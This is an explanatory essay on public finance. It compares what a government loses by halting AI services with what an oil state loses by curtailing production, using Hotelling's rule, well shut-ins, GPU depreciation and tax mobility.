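# Oil in the ground and AI in operation: does stopping AI cost a government more than cutting resource production?

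## The comparison between oil money and AI money, and what "stopping" means

Some governments fund most of their spending with money from oil, gas or minerals. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect that other governments will one day depend on AI in a similar way, by taxing the companies that build or use it as income from taxing wages shrinks. They usually make the comparison to warn about how such governments would treat their citizens. The comparison also raises the question of how much a government would give up by stopping AI, and whether that would be more than an oil state gives up by cutting production. An oil state that cuts production still has the oil to sell later, whereas an AI service earns nothing while it is stopped. However, governments seldom own the AI systems they would be stopping, while oil states often own their oil.

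### Rent, government take and the rentier state

Resource rent is what a natural resource earns above the full cost of extracting it, which includes a normal return on the capital invested. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to find, pump and ship, including the investors' normal return. The rent is $50. In *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024) attribute the potential for such rents to features that set mining and petroleum apart from other industries: the scale of the projects, deposits that cannot move, and the special problems of extracting a non-renewable resource.

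Government take is the share of an industry's profit or rent that reaches the treasury. If the state collects $35 of the $50 above, its take is 70% of the rent. *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries (FARI)* (Luca, 2016) lists the main ways governments collect it: royalties, corporate income tax, additional taxes on high profits, signing bonuses, a share of the oil itself, and direct state ownership in the project. These interact, so the headline rates are a poor guide to the total. The IMF models a project's cash flow over its life, applies all the instruments together, and calculates how much goes to the investor and how much to the government. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2020) points out that, to serve the government's aims, the take must still attract the investment needed to extract the resource, which roughly limits how high it can be.

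A large rent does not guarantee the government large revenue. In the early 1970s, Papua New Guinea's Panguna gold and copper mine turned out to be much richer than anyone had predicted, just as the prices of both metals rose sharply. The original agreement had anticipated neither development, and according to an IMF account, it left the newly independent government with a low and declining share of the windfall. The first taxes aimed specifically at resource rent came out of that experience.

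A rentier state gets most of its income from rents, usually from abroad, and little from taxing its own people. Political scientists use "rent" here more loosely than economists do. Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) gives three conditions for this kind of rent: the source is external, the income takes little work to generate, and the government is the main recipient. The classic case is the Gulf states' oil and gas income, which the economist Hazem Beblawi described in the 1980s. Every economy contains some rent, so the label is a matter of degree.

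Resource rents free a government from needing its taxpayers, but governments use that freedom very differently. Oman's rents came to slightly more than $8,000 per person in the years 1995 to 2014, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine quote in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Under Sultan Qaboos, the state spent heavily on public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had roughly the same rents per person and an autocrat who ruled for about as long, yet most of its people stayed in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when their political survival depends on it.

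### How the comparison entered writing on AI

Drago and Laine start from this freedom. They write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human labour across the economy, "looks a lot more like coal or oil" than like the plow or the computer. Their reasons are that AGI will take immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who earn rents from it won't need people for their revenue. A government in that position has less reason to pay for schools or hospitals, because educated and healthy workers no longer bring in the money. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil and mining.

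Drago and Laine also say the intelligence curse is taking hold once national budgets look more like those of Norway (about 30% from oil, on their figures) or Saudi Arabia (75%). For comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022. The test is rough, because *The Intelligence Curse* lists Norway among the states that get most of their revenue from oil, even though its share is only about 30%.

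Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that states have served their citizens fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI systems come to do a large share of the work, they will also generate a large share of the tax revenue, and the state will depend less on its people's skills and more on the profits of AI. They cite rentier states as an existing example of what happens then. Handing out AI wealth as public benefits complicates the picture, they add, because citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. Drago and Laine touch on this only lightly.

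Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) offer a third version of the comparison in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They want governments to charge a percentage tax on the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers bill by. The tax would apply to final consumers' use in the country where they use the model, so a country without its own AI companies could still collect it. Irwin, Wu and Barez want the tax in place before governments lose the incentive to pass it, and they too cite the rentier states. They overstate that case when they write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child mortality is hard to reconcile with that claim.

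These works examine how AI revenue affects a state's incentives towards its own people, but they say very little about what stopping AI would cost a government. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reject proposals to pause AI on the grounds that a pause needs a dangerous concentration of power, and their objection doesn't concern government revenue. Kulveit and colleagues get closer. They say that limits on AI will often mean "sacrificing potential value", that the temptation to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and that countries which hold back may lose ground to countries which don't, but they don't estimate the fiscal effects. Irwin and colleagues weigh the economic damage a token tax might do and the chance that AI companies would relocate to avoid it, but they don't consider a year in which nobody is allowed to sell tokens.

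A government that gets half its budget from AI would not necessarily lose half its budget by stopping AI. The share measures revenue in a normal year, but a government that stops an industry may get some of the money back later or collect it from somewhere else, so two states with the same share could lose very different amounts.

A second consequence, which Kulveit and colleagues do not draw out, is that most of the proposed remedies would make a later halt more expensive. They suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to redistribute money and subsidise human participation in key sectors. A token tax would do something similar. Both taxes would raise government revenue and make more public spending depend on AI continuing to run.

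### Three differences to test

The oil comparison has obvious weak points, and three of them matter when a government wants to stop. Each is a hypothesis about cost.

Under the storability hypothesis, stopping AI costs a government more than curtailment, a deliberate cut in resource production. Oil left underground can be sold later, so some of the revenue is only postponed, whereas an unused hour of computing can't be sold afterward. Drago and Laine remark that a country can't "run out" of AI as it can of oil, but whether something can run out is a separate question from whether it can be stored. Oil is both exhaustible and storable, while AI services are neither, although the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be stored. The hypothesis would fail if postponed oil sales lost most of their value, or if AI customers came back after a halt and bought what they had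 put off.

Ownership, however, is a reason to expect that stopping AI would cost a government less than cutting oil production. A state that owns its oil loses a large part of every dollar the industry fails to earn. Private companies, often foreign ones, own most AI, and a government that collects little of their income loses less when they stop. Of the Belfer Center's three conditions for rent, the last, that the government be the main recipient, is the biggest problem for the comparison with AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) argues that policy could change this through royalties on scarce computing power, public shares in infrastructure, licence fees or a social wealth fund, and cites Norway's petroleum fund as evidence that a state can turn concentrated rents into public wealth. If AI were halted, royalties would end, but a fund that had already invested in other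 assets would keep paying.

According to the mobility hypothesis, a government that stops AI may lose the revenue without stopping the activity. An oil field can't move, but an AI company can serve customers from data centres in another country. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational firms can also shift the ownership of intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax places. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists relocation among the reasons against taxing AI, and a company that would move to escape a tax has a stronger motive to escape a ban. Economists call it leakage when activity stopped in one country reappears in another. How much of this AI companies could do, and how fast, is an empirical question, since data centres and power connections take years to build.

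### Four kinds of stop

"Stopping AI" can mean at least four things, and they affect different parts of the government's budget. Some proposals already separate them. According to Drago and Laine, the campaign group PauseAI wants a global body to decide when developers may train models above a certain size and, separately, when anyone may deploy a general-purpose model.

Pausing the training of new AI models is comparable to halting oil exploration while existing wells keep pumping. Existing models stay in service, and the government keeps collecting tax on their sales. The revenue at risk is income tax on research staff, sales and property taxes on new data centres, and tax on chip suppliers' profits. Training is also a business expense, so in a country where AI companies are profitable and can deduct it immediately, a pause might even raise corporate tax receipts for a while. The bigger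 loss would come later, when the government would miss out on tax from the better models that would otherwise have been trained.

Withdrawing one model, for example because it has proved dangerous, mostly shifts revenue, as customers move to an older model from the same company or to a rival. The national treasury loses little if the rival pays tax in the same country, but more if it does not. Revenue from a token tax collected from users would hardly change unless the substitute were much cheaper. But if no other model can do what the withdrawn one did, the firms that relied on it lose output until a substitute appears.

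If a government bars AI from a whole sector, such as hospitals or bank lending, AI companies lose one group of customers. Those customers are probably affected more than the AI companies, as their costs rise and their taxable profits fall. Some of them will hire people to do the work again, and those people will pay income tax.

A general shutdown ends all of these revenue streams at once: tax on AI companies, tax on the extra profits of firms that use AI, and tax on the construction and equipment behind AI. Domestic customers cannot legally switch to another AI supplier. A general shutdown is the only one of the four cases that resembles an oil state shutting all its wells, and most of the alarming comparisons between AI and oil are implicitly about this case.

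### Counting the cost

The same accounting works for an oil field and for an AI service:

> Net fiscal cost = revenue lost from the industry + revenue lost from firms that use its product + compensation and support paid − revenue recovered later − revenue from whatever replaces it

- **Revenue lost from the industry** is everything the stopped companies and their staff would have paid the treasury, including dividends on any shares the state owns.
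- **Revenue lost from firms that use its product** is the tax that disappears when factories pay more for fuel, or when offices lose software that made them more productive.
- **Compensation and support paid** covers payments to owners, workers and regions, along with the extra cost of running public services that had come to rely on the product.
- **Revenue recovered later** is the tax on sales that the stop only postponed, with a reduction for the wait.
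- **Revenue from whatever replaces it** is the tax on the substitute, whether that is another fuel, another model or a person.

For AI, the users' lost revenue and the revenue from replacements are the hardest items to estimate, because they depend on how AI affects the tax base while it runs. *AI and the Economy* (2026) presents the optimistic case, in which AI raises productivity, the economy grows, and governments collect more without raising rates. On that view, a shutdown would shrink the whole tax base. Irwin and colleagues cite research by Casas and Torres which suggests that automation instead lowers government revenue, because taxes on labour are the largest source of it. If that is right, taxes from rehired workers would replace much of the revenue the treasury lost from AI, and in an extreme case a halt could leave the treasury better off. Both effects can occur at once in different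 industries, and the balance may shift as AI takes over more work, so it isn't safe to assume in advance whether a halt would raise or lower revenue.

The formula compares a government's revenue after a stop with the revenue that same government would otherwise have received. If an AI company moves abroad, the formula counts the lost revenue but not what another country's treasury may gain. The formula also leaves out the harm that the stop prevents, which is normally the reason for stopping. A finance ministry will resist a stop with a high net fiscal cost, but that cost doesn't show that the stop is a mistake.

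## What a stopped year costs an oil field and an AI service

A government that leaves oil underground can sell it later, but the value of that sale depends on the price at the time and the length of the wait. The economist Harold Hotelling set out the basic argument in a 1931 article, *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, and economists who write about the timing of extraction still start from it.

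### Hotelling's rule

If a barrel of oil earns $50 after extraction costs and the interest rate is 5%, an owner who sells it today and invests the money has $52.50 in a year. If the barrel would also earn $52.50 next year, the owner has no reason to prefer either date, but if it would earn less, selling now is better. When every owner sells now, today's price falls until the expected rise matches the interest rate again. The net price, which is the price minus the extraction cost, should therefore rise at the rate of interest. This is Hotelling's rule, written as p = p₀e^(γt), where p₀ is today's net price, γ is the interest rate and t is the time elapsed.

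If the rule held exactly, a government could close an oil field for three years at no cost in present value. It would receive the money later, plus exactly the interest it had missed.

Hotelling came to study mines through his work on the depreciation of machines. Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha (2022), in *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources*, examined his papers at Columbia University and found that in late 1924 he treated both subjects as problems of valuing a productive asset. His theory of depreciation, published in 1925, assumed that the asset runs at full capacity. He called that assumption "not even approximately true" of a mine, because the owner can choose how fast to work it. In his notes on mines he therefore added the constraint that output over the mine's whole life must add up to a fixed amount, so ore that the owner doesn't dig this year can still be dug later.

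A data centre has no such fixed total, so its unused hours are perishable capacity, which can't be saved for later. The storability hypothesis rests on this difference, and simple algebra shows how much the difference is worth.

### The cost of a three-year stop

Suppose an oil field pays the treasury 100 at the end of each year and has T years of output left. The net price grows at rate g, and the government discounts future money at interest rate r. Each year of waiting then multiplies the present value of a barrel by x = (1 + g)/(1 + r).

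If the government stops the field for h years, it loses the revenue of years 1 to h. The oil is still there, so the field runs h years longer than it otherwise would and earns revenue in years T + 1 to T + h. In the years between, the field produces the same amount with or without the stop. Each extra year comes exactly T years after one of the lost years, so its revenue is worth x to the power T as much today:

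> Share of lost revenue recovered = x^T
>
> Cost of the stop = revenue lost during the stop × (1 − x^T)

With r at 5%, g at zero and a three-year stop, the treasury goes without 300 in cash, which is worth 95 + 91 + 86 = 272 today. A field with 20 years of oil left earns the money back in years 21, 22 and 23, but those payments are worth only about 103 today, or 38% of the loss. If the field has 50 years left, the later payments are worth about 24 today, or 9% of the loss.

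The result depends heavily on the price. These are the shares recovered at an interest rate of 5%:

| Yearly growth of the net price | 10 years of oil left | 20 years left | 50 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0% | 61% | 38% | 9% |
| 3% | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The oil keeps its full value only in Hotelling's case (the bottom row), where g equals r. Real resource prices have gone long periods without an upward trend, so that case is a poor default assumption for a finance ministry.

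An AI service that pays the same 100 a year recovers none of the lost income, because the stopped years are not added at the end. The three-year stop costs 272, compared with about 170 for the 20-year field and 249 for the 50-year field. Being able to store its product therefore saves a state with fifty years of oil less than a tenth of the loss. The states with the most oil gain the least from storability because their extra years of production come latest.

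The recovered money also comes too late to help the budget during the stop. Both treasuries are short by 100 a year for three years, and the oil state has to cut spending, draw on savings or borrow. It can borrow against future oil, but a government that pays 10% interest should also discount at 10%, and at that rate the 20-year field recovers only 15% of the loss. An oil state that has just closed its fields may well have to pay a higher interest rate than usual.

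### What happens to a well while it is shut

The formula assumes that a field produces the same amount every year, but real wells don't. In *Hotelling under Pressure*, Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018) found that output from existing Texas wells did not respond to oil prices, while drilling of new wells responded strongly. They attribute this to reservoir pressure, which is high in a new well and falls as oil leaves the reservoir, slowing the flow. According to NBER's *Oil Prices and Production* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, an owner who holds oil back cannot sell all of it when the price peaks, because it comes out gradually over the rest of the well's life, including years when the discounted price is lower than today's.

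This explains why it could make sense to keep pumping in 1998 and 1999, when oil was very cheap. Futures prices implied that the price would rise faster than the rate of interest, so under Hotelling's simple rule the owners should have waited. A government faces the same limit, so it can't make up for a three-year stop by selling three years' worth of extra oil in the next boom unless it pays for new wells.

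However, reservoir pressure also reduces the government's loss. Pressure falls as oil leaves the reservoir, so a well that reopens should flow about as fast as on the day it closed. If a well's output declines by 10% a year and it would earn 100 in the first year, it would earn 73 in the fourth. If it is closed for the first three years, it earns 100 in the fourth instead. The recovery starts as soon as the well reopens, and at an interest rate of 5% and a constant price, the treasury gets back about 63% of the revenue it lost during the stop.

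Anderson and colleagues also derive a version of Hotelling's rule that applies to the revenue from drilling a well, net of costs. In their model, owners choose when to drill, and they lose little by drilling later when this rule holds. But shutting a well they have already drilled delays the return on money they have spent. A ban on new drilling should therefore cost a treasury much less than closing wells that already produce.

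This assumes that the well survives the stop undamaged. The Iran war, which began in late February 2026, tested this assumption. With the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to tankers, Gulf producers had nowhere to put their oil. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had storage for about a month's output, and Iraq and Kuwait for less than two weeks', according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in Khaleej Times' *Middle East oil restart hinges on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By June, producers had shut in more than 14 million barrels a day, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate in Al-Monitor's *Explainer-Middle East oil and gas output will take months to fully recover* (2026).

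*‘Exploding oil?!’ The Middle East is about to find out*, a CNN report (Goldman, 2026), describes how shutting wells can damage an oil field. Uneven pressure can deform the reservoir, water can seep in, pumps can corrode, and sand can settle in the equipment. But JPMorgan's head of commodities strategy, Natasha Kaneva, told CNN that the risk of permanent losses was "likely overstated", and producers who shut their wells early in the pandemic suffered no significant lasting damage. Wood Mackenzie's Fraser McKay expected the long shutdown to improve the flow of some wells, though he warned that restarting too fast could do long-term harm.

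Output figures since then mostly support Kaneva. OPEC+, the group of OPEC members and allies such as Russia, pumped 97% of its pre-war volume in October, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*. That figure includes countries the blockade did not affect. Iraq is a better test, because Wood Mackenzie had warned that it might need six to nine months to recover even without shipping constraints. By October it was reportedly producing over 300,000 barrels a day more than in February (Johnston, 2026, *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)*). Kuwait was pumping only about 75% of its pre-war output in early October, but Bloomberg's *Kuwait Oil Output at 75% of Prewar as Hormuz Transits Rise* (2026) links its recovery to the number of tankers sent through the strait despite the risk, so the wells may not be limiting its output.

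These stops lasted months, and the Gulf fields are among the world's best. Restarts have gone less well in the North Sea, where fields are old and closures long. Oil & Gas Online's *Reinstated Wells Produced 16 Million Boe In 2025* (2026) reports that 558 of the 2,298 wells on the UK continental shelf are shut in, and that the regulator expects operators to decommission many of them. Operators brought 56 wells back in 2025. Work on wells that year cost an average of £7.60 for each extra barrel of oil equivalent, which is cheap compared with the price of oil, but operators presumably chose the most promising wells. At the Davy gas field, several restarts failed in 2021. Its owner, Perenco, restarted two wells in April 2026, after five years, and permanently plugged four others, according to Rigzone's *Perenco Restarts Davy Gas Production in UK North Sea*.

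Even slight damage to the field would matter, because it reduces all future output, not only the three years that the government postponed. If the stop permanently lowers the 20-year field's output by 5%, the treasury recovers about 49 instead of 103. If the loss is just under 10%, it recovers nothing. For the 50-year field, a 1.5% loss is enough to eliminate the gain.

### Whether anyone will still want the oil

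In the basic example, the recovered revenue comes at the end of the field's life, when demand for oil is least certain. Economists use the term "stranded assets" for reserves and equipment that lose their value before the owner can use them. If electric cars and climate policy have destroyed the market by year 21, the 103 disappears and the oil state has lost as much as the AI state. The loss is the same if the government never reopens the field, as with the gas left in the ground at Groningen in the Netherlands.

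The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called one consequence of this risk the green paradox. Owners who expect climate policy to tighten have a reason to sell their oil sooner, so announcing a strict future policy may speed up extraction today. In the formula, these owners expect g to be low or negative. The same reasoning applies to governments, so the more firmly an oil state believes in the energy transition, the more it should expect to lose from a temporary cut.

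A large cut can also reduce later demand. Drivers who bought an electric car during the shortage, for example, won't go back to petrol when the Gulf reopens. The IEA expects world oil demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026 and regain 2 million in 2027, so most of the drop should be temporary. But it forecasts only a modest gain for transport fuels, "as high prices accelerate electrification and fuel efficiencies" (quoted in The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time*, 2026).

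Returning producers also face lower prices. North Sea Dated crude, a benchmark for physical cargoes, fell from $136 a barrel in early October to around $93 by mid-November, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus*. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027. An owner who held back a barrel in early October and sold it in mid-November got about a third less for it. When many producers stop at once, the price is high while they are closed and falls as they return. Producers that cut only part of their output do better because they sell the rest at the higher price.

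### What an idle AI service keeps

A share of zero may be too low for AI, because a company that stops its service still has the model and the chips. The model weights are the easiest part to keep. According to *To Store or To Regenerate* (2026), magnetic tape lasts about 30 years and costs roughly $10 per terabyte. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or about $20 worth of tape.

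A stored model can lose value during a stop as newer models lower the price customers will pay for it. If that price halved each year, the model would earn an eighth as much after a three-year stop as it did before. If the price fell by 20% a year, the model would earn about half as much. Both rates are only illustrations, and the true rate depends on how long a model stays near the frontier. The company would not recover the lost sales in either case, because the price would have fallen even without the stop. If the stop applied only to using AI and not to training it, the company could also restart with a newer model.

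The revenue lost by idling AI chips for a year depends on why the chips eventually go out of use. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from the American company Nvidia. If heat and electrical stress wear them out, a GPU switched off for a year keeps a year of working life, much as a field keeps its oil, so the deferral formula also applies to chips. A GPU with three years of use left would recover 86% of the lost revenue at constant rents, or 30% if rents fell by 30% a year. If chips go out of use because better ones arrive, the idle year's revenue is not recovered.

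Estimates of how long AI chips physically last vary widely. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts their useful life at one to three years. It relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thought GPUs under normal AI workloads survive one or two years, or three at most. A blog post, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites an older installation where over 95% of the well-cooled GPUs survived three years, and over 90% of those in the coolest positions survived six. Today's chips draw more power, so they may fail sooner. Still, a count of surviving chips is better evidence than one engineer's estimate, and it suggests that wear isn't the main limit on a chip's useful life.

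Obsolescence probably matters more. Nvidia's Blackwell generation runs AI models four to five times faster than the older H100, according to Princeton CITP, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) predicts that AI hardware will have a short economic life, mainly because better hardware keeps coming out. An old chip also takes up space and electricity that a new one could use. So the share recovered for chips is probably closer to zero than to 86%.

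Older chips stay useful for a while. theCUBE Research describes a GPU training new models for its first two years, then serving demanding customers, and finally doing simpler work in years five and six. Most large owners in its 2025 comparison wrote off their servers over six years. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry called such schedules a fraud and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro thought the fears were overblown.

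At first, rental prices seemed to prove Burry right. In an example from the software company Cast AI, an H100 rented for 88% less in September 2025 than in January 2024. In Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*, the company predicted further sharp falls. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, H100s would be uneconomic at any rent for data centres short of power.

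The hourly rent for an H100 then rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. By October even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. That article's source is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI and so has an interest in the result, but Silicon Data also found a rise in H100 rents.

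Rising rents make an AI stop more expensive, whereas a rising oil price can make it worthwhile to leave oil in the ground. An owner who had switched off an H100 from January to July would have lost seven months of rent. The chip could then have been let for nearly $3 an hour in August, but it would have earned that without the stop. Chips still lose value as they age. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices on eBay and found that by March 2026 the A100 had lost 84% of its original price, and the V100, from 2018, had lost over 99%.

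When the AI service returns, customers might buy what they had put off. A company can postpone a software rewrite until then, but it can't wait a year to answer customer enquiries. The AI companies would also need spare computing power to serve the backlog on top of normal demand. In spring 2026 they had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due by August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In a market that tight, a backlog would raise prices after the restart and recover some revenue, but it couldn't add many sales until new data centres opened.

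Stopping an AI service saves some money. An idle H100 draws 59 watts, compared with its rated 700, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) splits the hourly cost of a GPU into depreciation, electricity (including cooling and other overheads) and maintenance, which it sets at 3% of the purchase price per year. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, depreciation comes to about 68 cents an hour, and maintenance and electricity to about 10 cents each. Leaving the chip idle saves the owner 9 cents an hour in electricity and perhaps some maintenance, but loses nearly $3 an hour in rent at the August rate. The company could also lay off staff, but the treasury would then lose their income tax.

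### Counting the chips once

Estimates of what a halt would cost can easily count the same loss twice, as lost earnings and as the falling value of idle chips. At 5% interest, a chip that will earn 100 a year for three more years and then be worthless is worth 272 today. A year later it has two earning years left and is worth 186, whether or not it ran. An owner who ran it also has 100 in cash, so the stop costs 100. Adding the 86 that the chip lost in value would count part of that 100 again. Depreciation is a separate cost only if the stop itself makes the chip worth less than if it had run, for instance because it corroded in storage.

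Depreciation affects when the treasury loses revenue. Suppose an AI company takes in 100 a year, writes off 60 for its chips, has no other costs, and pays 20% tax on the remaining 40. The treasury collects 8. If the government stops the service for a year, the company pays no tax and records a loss of 60. Many tax systems let companies deduct such losses from later profits, which would reduce this company's later taxes by 12. The treasury would then lose 8 that year and 12 later, or two and a half times the tax it collects in a normal year. A private oil company's losses work the same way, except that the company still has the oil to sell and pay tax on later.

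### When one company stops, and when all of them do

If only one AI company stops, its rivals will have released better models and bought faster chips by the time it restarts, and its customers will probably have signed contracts with those rivals. The company's owners could lose far more than the revenue of the stopped years, even if taxes from its rivals make up most of the treasury's loss.

If every AI company in the world stopped both training and selling, chips and models would become obsolete more slowly, and no rival could take a stopped company's customers. Chip makers would have far fewer buyers and less money to develop the next generation. In the extreme case, the whole industry would start again where it left off. Owners would be much better off than if their company stopped alone.

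A stop can be much worse for a treasury that expects AI revenue to grow. Suppose the revenue would be 100 in the first year, grow by 20% a year until year ten and then stay level. If the industry returns after three years to where it would have been without the stop, the treasury loses about 328 in present value. If the industry resumes from where it stopped, all later growth also arrives three years late, and the loss is about 1,120. The storage advantage of the 20-year oil field, worth 103, is small compared with that difference.

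A country that stops alone falls somewhere in between. Its companies restart behind their foreign rivals, but they can buy the better chips developed in the meantime, so it may catch up faster than the world could after a general halt. A worldwide stop also carries a risk familiar from the oil market in November 2026. All the idle computing power would come back at about the same time, and if many customers had learned to do without it, rents could fall just when the treasury was counting on the money.

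## Who owns the revenue, and whether it can leave

In the examples so far, the oil field and the AI service each pay the treasury 100 a year. In practice, governments usually take a much larger share of oil profits than of other companies' profits, largely because an oil field can't move.

### Why governments can tax oil so heavily

The earlier barrel sells for $80 and costs $30. A 70% tax on the $50 of rent leaves the investors $15 more than they needed, so they still drill. They can't earn the same rent by drilling somewhere else, because it comes from this deposit. But the tax has to fall on the rent, because a royalty of 70% of the sale price would take $56 and leave $24, which doesn't cover the costs, and nobody would develop the field. In many petroleum-rich countries, extractive industries bring in more than half of government revenue, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Regimes for Extractive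 Industries* (2012).

Mobile capital gives a government much less room to tax. Suppose a data centre would earn 10% a year before tax in any of several countries, and most of them tax that income at 20%, leaving investors with 8%. If one country charges 40%, investors would keep only 6% there, so they build elsewhere and that country collects nothing. Governments respond by undercutting one another's tax rates, which economists call tax competition. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* warns that if countries compete this way for computing clusters and AI companies, the public share of AI income can stay low even while that income grows.

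Some AI companies may come to earn far more than a normal return, and in principle a government could tax that surplus as heavily as an oil rent. But the surplus comes from the model and the brand, which a company can own from almost any country. The company's customers are much harder to move, which favours taxing sales, for example through a token tax. Existing treaties make it harder to tax the profit in the customers' country. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) attributes this to a century-old rule, common in bilateral tax treaties, that a country can tax a company's profits only if the company is physically present there. The rule puts tech profits largely out of reach for most governments.

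### Vernon's obsolescing bargain, asset by asset

Before an oil company drills, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the investment has to offer good terms. Once the company has paid for wells and pipelines, it can't take them away, and the government can demand more. Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, uses Vernon's phrase "What have you done for me lately?" to sum up the host government's attitude after the company arrives.

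Suppose $20 of the $30 cost per barrel goes on finding the oil and drilling, and $10 on pumping and shipping. Before anyone drills, the government can take at most $50 a barrel. Afterwards it can take almost $70 and the company will still pump, because shutting the field wouldn't bring back the $20.

Investors know this, and according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute, they prefer terms that let them recover their costs early. The World Bank notes that governments have to compensate investors for the risk to attract new projects. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments have expropriated foreign investors in mining and petroleum more often than the size of those industries would suggest. In Boadway and Keen's (2013) analysis, a government has a reason to change its royalty after the investment is made that doesn't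 apply to a tax on rent.

A government with this kind of power over an industry collects more from it, so it has more to lose by stopping it. But assets that the company can't move will still be there when the stop ends. Some kinds of AI company assets are much easier to move than others.

In AI, the closest thing to an oil well is a data centre's building and power connection. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) puts the building's life at fifteen to thirty years. Once it is built, a government can raise the property tax or the price of electricity, and the owner can only pay or abandon the building.

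But the owner of the chips inside can ship them to another country, unless export controls forbid it. According to Wossnig, frontier chips become obsolete in two to three years, so an AI company chooses a location again with every generation of hardware, while an oil company makes its biggest decision about location once. A government that imposed harsh terms on the AI company last time will have to offer better ones.

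Model weights give a government almost no hold over the company, because the company can keep copies in several countries. A government that seized a copy could run the model itself, though perhaps not profitably for long, since Wossnig estimates that models are replaced in about eighteen months. Researchers and engineers can take jobs abroad. Family ties and visa rules slow them down, but a three-year halt would give many of them a reason to leave.

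Profits are the easiest thing to move, because a company can change where they are legally booked by rewriting contracts between its own subsidiaries. According to Wossnig, a British customer of a provider such as OpenAI contracts with the Irish subsidiary or the American parent, so there may be little profit in Britain to tax.

So Vernon's bargain applies fairly well to buildings and power lines and badly to the rest. Vernon noticed that the idea had limits for mobile firms. In his last book (1998), he described European and Japanese multinationals that were growing "more footloose" and threatening to leave unless their home governments gave them more privileges.

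A government can also depend on the company that supplies its AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" systems that companies now sell to governments with the concessions that British and American oil companies held in the Middle East. The oil companies needed access to a resource in a particular place, whereas AI companies sell something they advertise as a resource every country can "grow". A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access, a power no oil company had over a reserve in the ground.

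Owning the equipment may not end that dependence. Yew and colleagues point out that oil states still relied on foreign expertise after they nationalised their industries, partly because local staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery. They see a similar risk in Nvidia's AI software, some of which requires a paid licence for each chip when used commercially. A government could presumably switch off its national data centre on its own, but it might need its suppliers' cooperation to restart it.

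### What a country that imports AI has at stake

Wossnig simulates how much tax a government could collect when foreigners own the AI. The simulation has 2,000 households and runs for 600 periods, during which robots take over much of the routine work and AI most of the cognitive work. The foreign company that owns the AI charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy. Local firms pay this as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits. In the mature economy, the fee is about 13% of annual national output.

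Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. The fee is deductible, and competition has driven the remaining profit on machines to about zero. Other taxes do better:

| Policy | Revenue from capital, % of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on robots or AI | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
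| 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

The foreign share is high because the owner is assumed to spend its rent on local companies. If it instead takes all the rent home as goods, the foreign share falls to zero, but the country's output also shrinks.

The table gives an idea of the direct revenue loss from a halt, although Wossnig models taxes rather than a halt. A country that relied on ordinary corporate tax would lose almost no revenue from the AI owner if it stopped the AI. With the 10% levy, it would lose revenue equal to 3.7% of output a year. If the government normally collects 40% of output, that is about 9% of its revenue, which is a serious loss but much smaller than an oil state's.

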